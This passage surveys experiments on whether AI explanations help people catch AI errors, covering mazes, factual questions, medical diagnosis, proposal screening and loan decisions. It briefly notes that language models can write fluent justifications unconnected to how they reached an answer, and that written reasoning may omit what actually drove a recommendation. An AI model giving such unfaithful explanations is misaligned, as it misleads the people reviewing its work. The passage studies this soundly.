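In most of the early experiments where explanations seemed to make people more accurate, the AI was much better at the task than the people it advised, so anything that persuaded them to agree with it would have raised their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered the law-school admission questions described earlier. Everyone who had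 the AI's help saw its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law-school questions.

On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining its answer. Explanations didn't reliably improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

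Book reviews were a partial exception, because with highlights people were about five percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people judged correctly on their own. Participants also learned the right answer after each review, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried showing people the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI's unsure answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. For each kind of review, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 examples it was unsure about, so doubting it more could help only if people did so on the other seven.

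### Mazes with the path drawn in

Vasconcelos and colleagues used a maze task so that they could vary the effort of checking an AI's advice. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path to that exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The first experiment used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. On the small and medium mazes, a highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the large ones, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Following a drawn line until it hits a wall is much easier than solving a large maze.

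The researchers then varied the form of the explanation. These are the results for the large mazes:

| Shown with the suggested exit | Overreliance |
|---|---|
| Written directions ("left, up, right…") | About the same as with no explanation |
| Highlighted path | Lower than with no explanation |
| Highlighted path that stops at the wall | Lower than with no explanation, but not clearly lower than with the full path |
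| Highlighted path that turns blue after the wall | 0% |

Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace them through the maze word by word. This supports the idea that ease of checking matters more than whether there is an explanation. The 0% overreliance rate comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. It shows that overreliance can disappear when an error is obvious, though a larger group would probably have accepted a few wrong suggestions.

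In the fourth experiment, 114 people worked on large mazes and earned 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger. They received no feedback in this part of the experiment, so the effect of money can be separated from that of feedback, which was not possible in the puzzle experiment in the previous section. Half of the participants saw the highlighted path, which reduced overreliance more than twice as much as the fiftyfold increase in the bonus, according to the paper's statistical estimates.

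People would also pay for an explanation they could check easily. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between a maze that paid 100 credits and showed only the AI's suggestion, and one that paid less but included an explanation. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. The difference was worth just under 2 cents, but it fits the view that people weigh effort against reward.

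The mazes were an unusually favourable test of explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible error and participants had practised on mazes where they learned whether they were right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't provide such perfect explanations. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques whose explanations take much less work to check than the task itself, and that "maybe we need to build some."

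### Hard because it takes long, or hard because it is unclear

Unlike a large maze, which has one right exit that anyone who keeps going will find, many professional decisions are hard because several answers remain plausible however long one looks. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. As in the earlier Munich experiment, the 200 participants guessed professions from short biographies with an AI's help. About half of them also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction.

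The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. A biography counted as easy if more than 80% of people chose the same profession, and as hard if fewer than 60% did. The researchers analyzed 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong. They chose ones for which most people in an earlier trial had not given the AI's answer themselves, so people who accepted that answer were more likely to be following the AI.

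On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted fewer wrong predictions. The benefit shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have increased overreliance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI's reasons against. The evidence is modest, because the change with difficulty was statistically reliable for how often people accepted wrong predictions but not for how often they chose the right profession. Even on easy biographies, people who saw a wrong AI prediction, with or without highlights, did worse than people who had no AI.

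Explanations therefore helped with hard mazes and easy biographies, where people could recognise an error once they saw it. A loan file can be hard to search or hard to judge. Finding one undeclared payment in three months of bank statements is like searching a large maze, and highlighting the right line would save the reviewer most of the work. Deciding whether an applicant's new freelance career is too risky is more like judging an ambiguous biography, and highlighting the word "freelance" would leave the reviewer as unsure as before.

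### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually give an explanation with their answers, and many add links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both features with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right on half of the questions, and its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

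| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both. Sources alone increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, as an aid to checking should.

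Sources alone are not always the best choice, however. If Theta is right with probability $q$, and people respond to it in the same way whatever its accuracy, they will be right more often with both features than with sources alone when

$$0.799q + 0.231(1-q) > 0.734q + 0.318(1-q).$$

This is true once $q$ is above about 57%. If the system is right 90% of the time, showing both would make about 74% of final answers right, compared with 69% for sources alone. The explanation would still lead people to accept more of the system's wrong answers, but the system would give far fewer of them.

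189 of the 308 people never opened a source, and overall they clicked on at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Some of this gap may be because more careful people chose to click. Those who clicked also took about twice as long.

A link can also make an answer look trustworthy to someone who never opens it. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they found answers with sources more credible. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so it can't show what happens when sources are fake, irrelevant or inaccurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* draws on the experiment to distinguish cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative, and a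 citation can only add authority for a reviewer who never clicks it.

Contradictions were another sign of error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The three questions themselves may explain part of the difference, because the researchers found the contradictions in Theta's text rather than assigning them at random.

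Showing people the evidence without arguing for an answer can encourage them to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were true, with the source document available as a PDF. Some also saw relevant passages from the document, and others saw an explanation by a language model. Both additions made people faster without making them less accurate overall. But the explanation made people rely on the AI more, which was associated with missing more of its errors. The passages made them rely on it less. In the same way, the loan reviewer would see the relevant line from the bank statement, without a paragraph on why the applicant deserves the loan.

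### When understanding turns into trust

Even an explanation that helps people check may have side effects. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had counted toward the recommendation. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

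On average, participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one on 1.0 of the 12 cars, and corrected a wrong answer on 0.6, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far it was responsible for the outcome. People who had seen the weights found it more transparent. The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to harmful switches:

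| Link from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. For example, a loan reviewer might read a clear list of weights, conclude that the system is competent, and feel that a bad loan would be partly the system's fault.

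However, only the weights were assigned at random. Participants rated the AI after they had finished, so those who had often followed it may have called it competent to justify their choices. The correlation between seeing the weights and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance with 200 people. Matschak and colleagues' results suggest how explanations might increase overreliance, but they don't establish that these explanations did.

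### Why a default is harder to check than a maze

Fok and Weld compare verification to group problem-solving in which one member has the right answer and must convince the others. According to Laughlin and Adamopoulos, that member can convince them when everyone accepts the same rules, the problem contains enough information to settle the answer, the others know enough to recognise a solution, and the member has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A path drawn through a maze meets these conditions. Everyone knows that a path may not cross a wall, and all the walls are on the page.

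An explanation cannot show whether a prediction of default is correct, because the borrower's file does not contain enough information. Fok and Weld describe two borrowers with identical applications, one of whom repays while the other defaults. No explanation based on those applications could show which borrower will default. The reviewer can check the facts behind the prediction, such as income and debts, but cannot check the outcome because it has not happened yet.

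A false fact in an explanation doesn't prove that the recommendation is wrong. If an AI recommends a maze exit and shows a path that crosses a wall, another path might still lead to that exit. Similarly, a loan applicant who overstated his income might still earn enough to repay. Recommendations that compare several options are harder to check. Fok and Weld expect that a path to one exit would not help someone who had to find the nearest of three, because that person would need to see the shortest path to each. In the same way, an explanation that covers only the chosen candidate doesn't let a recruiter verify that the system picked the best of three.

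An explanation that exposes false facts can still be worth a great deal. Suppose the system recommends approving 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 have overstated their income. Thirty of those 100 would default, as would 45 of the other 900. If a line comparing stated income with salary deposits lets the reviewer find and refuse all 100, she prevents 30 defaults and turns away 70 people who would have repaid. At $9,000 per default and $1,000 per good loan, the lender gains

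$$30 \times \$9{,}000 - 70 \times \$1{,}000 = \$200{,}000.$$

She caught every error that the documents could reveal, but her overreliance is still 60% by the usual measure because she accepted 45 of the 75 wrong recommendations.

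## Reasoning written by a language model

A line showing an applicant's stated income next to their salary deposits covers only one comparison, and someone has to design it. A language model can write a fluent paragraph supporting any recommendation within seconds, so written reasoning is the easiest explanation for a lender to add. In Kim and colleagues' study of factual questions, though, written explanations made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Other researchers have tested such explanations in hiring, funding and medical decisions, where people often know things the system doesn't.

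### Steps before the answer and reasons after it

Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Chen, Gao and Liang point out in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) that these steps are meant to improve the answer, not to persuade a reader. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can change the result. A model that would otherwise have recommended approving an applicant may recommend refusal if it first writes down the applicant's income and subtracts the debts.

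A model can also write a justification once the answer is fixed. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict from short profiles whether students would pass a course and whether people earned more than a certain income. They instructed it to give its prediction first and then explain it in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The style changed how forceful the explanations were, but the prediction was the same in all three styles for 111 of 116 profiles.

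Sometimes one system makes the recommendation and another writes the reasons. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used an image classifier to diagnose skin conditions and a language model, GPT-4V, to explain each diagnosis. GPT-4V could describe the photograph and give reasons for the diagnosis, but its text did not record how the classifier had reached that diagnosis.

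Steps written before the answer are more closely connected to it, but they can still omit factors that influenced it. Most of a model's computation never appears as text, so an applicant's address could influence a recommendation without being mentioned in the steps. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) examines this problem. Many products also show users only a shortened version of the steps.

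Suppose the loan reviewer reads in the model's explanation that the applicant's income comfortably covers the payments. She can check that claim against the bank statements, but even if it is true, it may not be why the system recommended approval. A well-written explanation is also weak evidence that the recommendation is right, since the model could have written an equally good one for the opposite answer.

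### Knowing something the AI does not

Chen and colleagues tested whether visible reasoning stops people from using their own knowledge. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates. The researchers generated the right answers with a formula that combined three ratings from 1 to 5, giving education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5. Participants didn't know the formula and had to judge from ten past decisions how much each rating mattered.

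For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which stood for what a manager might learn by meeting the candidate. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

The missing rating could easily reverse a decision. A candidate rated 4 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for fit scores 4 + 4.8 + 1.5 = 10.3, while one rated 3 on everything scores 11.1. An AI given only the education and experience ratings would rank the first candidate higher, even though the second has the higher total.

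Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. They earned 7.5 cents for each right answer at either stage and never learned which answers were right. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, one watched brief reasoning appear word by word, and one watched extensive reasoning appear the same way.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information | Agreement, participant knows more | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
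|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the extra rating, and it made them much more accurate. But people who saw reasoning departed from the AI's recommendation less often once they had information the AI lacked, and they gained less from that information. They had already committed to an answer of their own, so they were not simply adopting the first answer they saw.

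The effect on any one person was small, since a rise in agreement from 77.3% to 81.3% is less than one extra candidate in 20. The accuracy figures may also exaggerate the harm, because each gain is the difference between accuracy on the first 20 candidates and on the last 20. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20, when the AI was the better judge and agreeing with it was sensible. Part of the drop in the gain from 18.2 to 15.0 points is therefore due to higher accuracy on those early candidates.

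Extensive reasoning did not produce more agreement than brief reasoning. Chen and colleagues rewrote the model's raw steps, and the extensive version gave three arguments, all leading to the recommendation. Raw steps often include doubts and changes of direction, and seeing them might have made readers more cautious.

A loan reviewer is in a similar position if she has phoned the applicant's employer and learned that his contract ends in two months. A paragraph about his income and savings that doesn't mention the contract gives her no reason to discount what she learned, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that she might do so anyway.

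### Advice to reject

Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and their colleagues ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 real global health proposals should advance to the next round. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, their 2025 conference paper, covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, or with the recommendation and a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. Each evaluator worked under two of these conditions.

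The team's conclusions became more critical of narratives over time. An early draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, reported that evaluators with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a criterion that called for judgement, evaluators followed the advice 12 points more often if it came with a narrative, but a narrative made no difference on factual criteria. This was true of both experts and community screeners, although "expert" meant someone connected to MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer, not necessarily someone with medical training.

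One hopeful result in the early draft was that evaluators who clicked more on GPT-4's factual reasons for failing a proposal overrode its recommendation more often, especially when they were given a narrative. But evaluators chose how much to click, so those who already doubted the advice may have looked harder at it.

In the conference paper, evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than with none, but narratives were no better than recommendations alone. According to the paper, narratives might also lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a stronger conclusion in the newest version, that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with narratives did not. Narratives made evaluators particularly likely to follow advice to reject, and these evaluators turned down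 many more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

The researchers call a person's correct rejection of bad advice a productive override. According to Wright, the newest version attributes the loss of such overrides to narratives "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

The size of the effect of narratives on overall agreement is uncertain. Wright reports that narratives increased compliance, but Okoone's company blog post *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports agreement of roughly 75% both with and without narratives, compared with 54% for evaluators who had no AI. The two accounts could both be right if narratives made people follow more advice to reject and less advice to advance, leaving the overall agreement rate about the same.

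Advice to reject may be more persuasive because it is easier to argue for. A paragraph about one serious weakness can be a complete case against a proposal, while a case for advancing it has to cover every criterion. Okoone reports that the researchers connect the result with negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. A loan reviewer also knows that a wrong refusal is unlikely to be discovered.

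For MIT Solve, wrongly rejecting a proposal was probably worse than wrongly advancing one, because later rounds could still eliminate a weak proposal, but a promising one that failed the first screening was not reviewed again. The experiment shows that narratives moved evaluators away from the expert panel's verdict. That verdict was itself a judgement, so the experiment can't show which proposals would have succeeded.

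### Neutral text and persuasive text

If narratives work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should produce more agreement. Marusich and colleagues tested this on 320 people, using GPT-4o's predictions about students and incomes. Each participant saw 20 profiles, with either a prediction alone or a prediction and one of the three styles of explanation, and learned after each answer whether it was right. The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase agreement and reduce accuracy.

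Neutral explanations clearly increased agreement compared with predictions alone. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and extremely persuasive ones did not increase agreement any further. Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme versions unconvincing. Participants also took longer to answer after reading these versions.

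Average accuracy was about the same in all groups. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but this difference seemed smaller when they had explanations. Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the result for overall agreement.

Of the people who saw only the AI's predictions, 30% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those who also saw neutral explanations and 23% of those who saw either kind of persuasive explanation. These differences could easily be due to chance.

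A lender therefore can't avoid the problem just by asking for a neutral tone. In Chen and colleagues' study, brief reasoning was as influential as extensive reasoning, and in this experiment plain explanations were at least as influential as forceful ones. Participants in this experiment also got feedback after every answer, so they had a better chance than a loan reviewer of discovering that a convincing explanation can be wrong.

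### How often the AI has to be right

As with Kim and colleagues' explanations, extra agreement can still help overall if the AI is right often enough. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures needed to calculate how often the AI must be right.

In one experiment, 257 medical students each chose treatments in 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case offered five medicines, one of which was right. Students divided 100 percentage points among the five according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without a written explanation, and divided the points again. Their accuracy was the share of points they gave to the right medicine, and they earned more for better estimates. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the cases in the question bank, while the students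 had averaged 61.7% on a similar test beforehand.

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability $q$, explanations raise average accuracy when

$$6.3\,q > 4.9\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > \frac{4.9}{6.3+4.9} \approx 44\%.$$

GPT-4o was well above this break-even point, and explanations raised average accuracy by about 0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3 points. So an employer who cares only about average accuracy would have reason to show them.

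Agreeing with the AI more often can't by itself make people more accurate than the AI. Students with explanations scored 72.1% when GPT-4o named one medicine and 70.4% when it gave probabilities for its top two, compared with 68.1% and 67.7% without explanations. Putting all 100 points on GPT-4o's first choice would have scored about 73.4%. If a lender's explanations help only by increasing agreement, the lender could get the same benefit more cheaply by accepting the recommendations automatically. Lenders employ reviewers because they may catch errors, and these explanations made students worse at catching them.

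Khanna and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how people update their beliefs. Suppose a student thinks the recommended medicine has a 30% chance of being right, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall equally on the other four medicines, the recommendation should multiply those odds by

$$\frac{0.73}{0.27/4} \approx 10.8.$$

Her confidence in the medicine should rise to about 82%. If a fluent explanation leads her to give the recommendation twice as much weight, her confidence rises to about 90%, as if the AI were 84% accurate. The extra weight would be justified if the AI produced good explanations mainly when its answers were right. Khanna and colleagues assume that it doesn't, because a model generates its explanation from what it has observed and has no separate access to the truth.

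The researchers calculated how accurate a perfectly rational person would have had to think the AI was to make the same estimates as the students. For recommendations with explanations, this implied accuracy was 88.2% when GPT-4o was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, both above the true figure of about 73%. The students gave wrong advice less weight than right advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but they still gave wrong advice too much weight.

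Explanations also made students change their estimates more, especially when the advice was wrong. The researchers interpret this as students becoming worse at telling right advice from wrong. But students probably agreed with right advice more often to begin with, so they had less to change.

In Khanna and colleagues' study, when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if it gave probabilities and by 3.1 points if it named a single medicine. The researchers had expected probabilities to protect students by showing that the AI's recommendation was uncertain. The explanations may have removed the justified doubt that the probabilities had raised.

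The break-even point also depends on the reader. Among capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves, explanations raised accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 when it was wrong. Explanations would therefore help these students only if the AI were right more than about 78% of the time, and GPT-4o's explanations slightly lowered their average accuracy. Among less capable, overconfident students, the benefit was about four times the harm, which puts the break-even point near 20%. These comparisons were exploratory and involved small groups. If they hold up, persuasive explanations could do the most harm to the accuracy of the reviewers most likely to catch an error.

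### Break-even points for approvals and refusals

The 44% figure treats every mistake as equally costly. Suppose explanations changed the loan reviewer's behaviour by the same amounts, so that she followed right recommendations 6.3 percentage points more often and wrong ones 4.9 points more often. As in the earlier examples, a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default loses $9,000. Explanations for approvals then pay when

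$$0.063 \times 1{,}000\,q > 0.049 \times 9{,}000\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > 87.5\%.$$

For refusals, the two amounts are reversed. Following a correct refusal saves $9,000, and following a wrong one loses $1,000. The break-even point falls to about 8%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 94% of the approvals and 50% of the refusals were right, so the lender would profit from explaining both. In the town with more defaults, only 88% of approvals were right, and explaining them would be barely profitable. Explaining refusals would remain profitable even if most of them were wrong.

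The lender would make that profit while turning away some good applicants. If half of 100 recommended refusals are wrong, the reviewer would turn away about three more people who would have defaulted and two or three more who would have repaid, and the lender would gain roughly $26,000. The influence of written advice to reject was a drawback for MIT Solve, but it could benefit a lender, which would see no sign of a problem in its profits.

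These figures only illustrate the method, since loan reviewers may not respond to explanations as medical students do. A lender could measure its own break-even points using old files with known outcomes. It would show explanations on a random half of the files and compare how often reviewers follow right and wrong advice with and without them. It would need to do this separately for approvals and refusals.

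### Lay people and doctors

Xu and colleagues' study of skin diagnosis, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, compared written explanations with other kinds. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the classifier was right on ten of them. The researchers measured how much accuracy changed when people had the AI's help:

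| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. They therefore raise average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The classifier was right on 83% of the photographs, and people gained 7.7 points on average with written explanations and 4.8 with confidence alone. The difference between these averages was not statistically reliable, but the additional loss of accuracy when the AI was wrong was statistically reliable.

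A second break-even point is the AI accuracy above which this kind of help is better than none. It is 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%, with written explanations and about 63% with confidence alone. An AI that was right 60% of the time would therefore have made these people slightly less accurate with either format.

In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described features that were absent. More often, they applied real medical criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present, an error that someone without training would struggle to notice. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident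 tone.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the most likely diseases from a photograph, a much harder task. AI help greatly improved their accuracy, and wrong advice had almost no effect on it. Accuracy rose most, by 25.8 points, when the doctors saw no explanation and least, by 17.7 points, when they saw a written one, but this difference could be due to chance. Written explanations brought the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy.

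In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports an argument by Xu, the study's lead author, that doctors check the AI's explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Doctors working alone put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy much.

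The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students to allow for its difficulty. The students were more likely than the doctors to be what the study calls deferential, meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. But someone who ignored the AI and failed the cases it got wrong would also count as deferential. The comparison suggests that training helps people resist bad advice, but does not show by how much.

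The doctors' resistance may also depend on having formed a view first. Among those with written explanations, the share who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the AI's output before giving their own diagnosis, the largest rise for any format. This evidence is weak because the 153 doctors were divided among eight groups. But loan reviewers usually see the recommendation and the file together, so they may respond to the explanation more like the lay people did.

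### When written reasoning helps people catch errors

Some experiments have found that written reasoning helps people reject wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had radiologists assess patient cases either without AI or with a language model that gave a diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. According to LMU Klinikum (2026), the AI improved performance most when it explained its reasoning, because the steps exposed its assumptions and helped doctors question them. Short answers and bare lists could encourage misplaced confidence. The result may differ from that of Xu and colleagues partly because the radiologists were working in their own specialty, unlike the primary care doctors in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

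Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the benefit of explanations depended on the task. In their first experiment, 27 people had to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In a second experiment with similar puzzles, written explanations were again no better than the AI's answer alone.

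The results were very different for law-school admission questions, which test logical reasoning. The AI answered 60% of them correctly, and each group had 20 people.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
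| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people follow right answers and correct wrong ones, so they would have helped however often the AI was right. People who had the explanations did better than the AI alone, which they couldn't have done just by agreeing with it more. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

In Bansal and colleagues' study, written arguments did not reliably help participants with the same kind of question, but Cohen and colleagues used a much newer model, whose explanations may have been clearer. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

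Logic questions also resemble mazes in that a careful reader can find the faulty step in any argument for a wrong answer. An argument for granting a loan, by contrast, can be sound at every step and still lead to a bad decision because the file lacks a relevant fact. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the AI could have reasoned perfectly from education and experience and still recommended the wrong candidate. Participants had to remember the rating that the AI had not been given, since studying its reasoning would not have revealed the error.

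## Loan decisions in which people could choose whether to see the reasons

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers decided who would see an explanation. At work, a loan reviewer may have to click to see one, and she may not bother. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied this choice in two experiments. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Chan reports that people whose bonus depended on repayment sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations.

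### Two borrowers and a bonus

Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender making real, interest-free loans of $10,000. They read about two unemployed borrowers, including their income, race and gender. An AI rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. In Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants could accept the AI's recommendation and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* instead describes the choice as allocating one loan between the two borrowers. In both versions, participants knew the lender might act on their decision.

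According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 if the loan was repaid. The researchers planned to recruit 2,500 people, half for each kind of pay. Most would see the AI's prediction automatically, and a smaller group would first choose whether to see it. Participants could then choose whether to see an explanation before they decided, except in comparison groups that always or never saw one.

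One explanation only vaguely described how a neural network predicts risk. Others added SHAP weights for the high-risk borrower's financial details, either alone or with race and gender. Before choosing, some participants read a hint that the AI might use financial factors, and others read that it might use demographic ones.

### More demand for predictions, less for explanations

When they had the choice, about 80% of participants asked for the prediction but only about 45% asked for the explanation. People with the repayment bonus were more likely than those on fixed pay to ask for the prediction, and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Altiorem also gives this difference as a relative increase of 19.5%, which implies that about 45% of people on fixed pay and about 54% of those with the bonus avoided the explanation. The difference was about 10 percentage points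 in a group where Chan drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

Suppose low-risk borrowers repay 80% of the time and high-risk borrowers 60%. Someone who earns $1 if the loan is repaid and chooses at random between one borrower of each type can expect 70 cents. Following an AI prediction of which borrower is low-risk raises this to 80 cents. An explanation can't raise it further if she already plans to follow the prediction. But it might show that the AI counted race against the other borrower, and she might then feel obliged to choose that borrower and give up some of her expected bonus. Someone on fixed pay would lose no money by finding this out.

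If this account is right, the difference between the two pay groups should depend on what the explanation might reveal. Chan tested this by replacing the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. The difference almost vanished. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. If people with the repayment bonus had been in more of a hurry, or less interested in how the AI worked, they should have avoided these explanations more often than the other group too.

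Choosing not to know did not protect people from blame. In another part of the experiment, participants could reduce the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision, paying one cent for each dollar they took away. On average, they took 13.3% of the earnings of people who had the repayment bonus and accepted a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the rating. Not knowing may still have made those people feel better about their decision.

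### Overrides when race or gender counted against a borrower

When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem reports this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies that the share treating them equally rose from about 18% to about 26%. Roughly three-quarters still followed the AI.

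Participants might have overridden the AI because they thought a prediction based on race was likely to be wrong. To test this, Chan also paid them to estimate how well the AI would perform. Controlling for these estimates did not change the increase in overrides, so doubts about accuracy probably don't explain it.

An explanation can't affect people who never open it. If 45% of reviewers opened the explanation, and those reviewers overrode the AI 7.4 percentage points more often, overrides would rise by only about three points across all reviewers. The true effect could be smaller, because the people most likely to be influenced by an explanation are those who avoid it for fear of feeling obliged to act on it.

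### Fairness and accuracy as reasons to override

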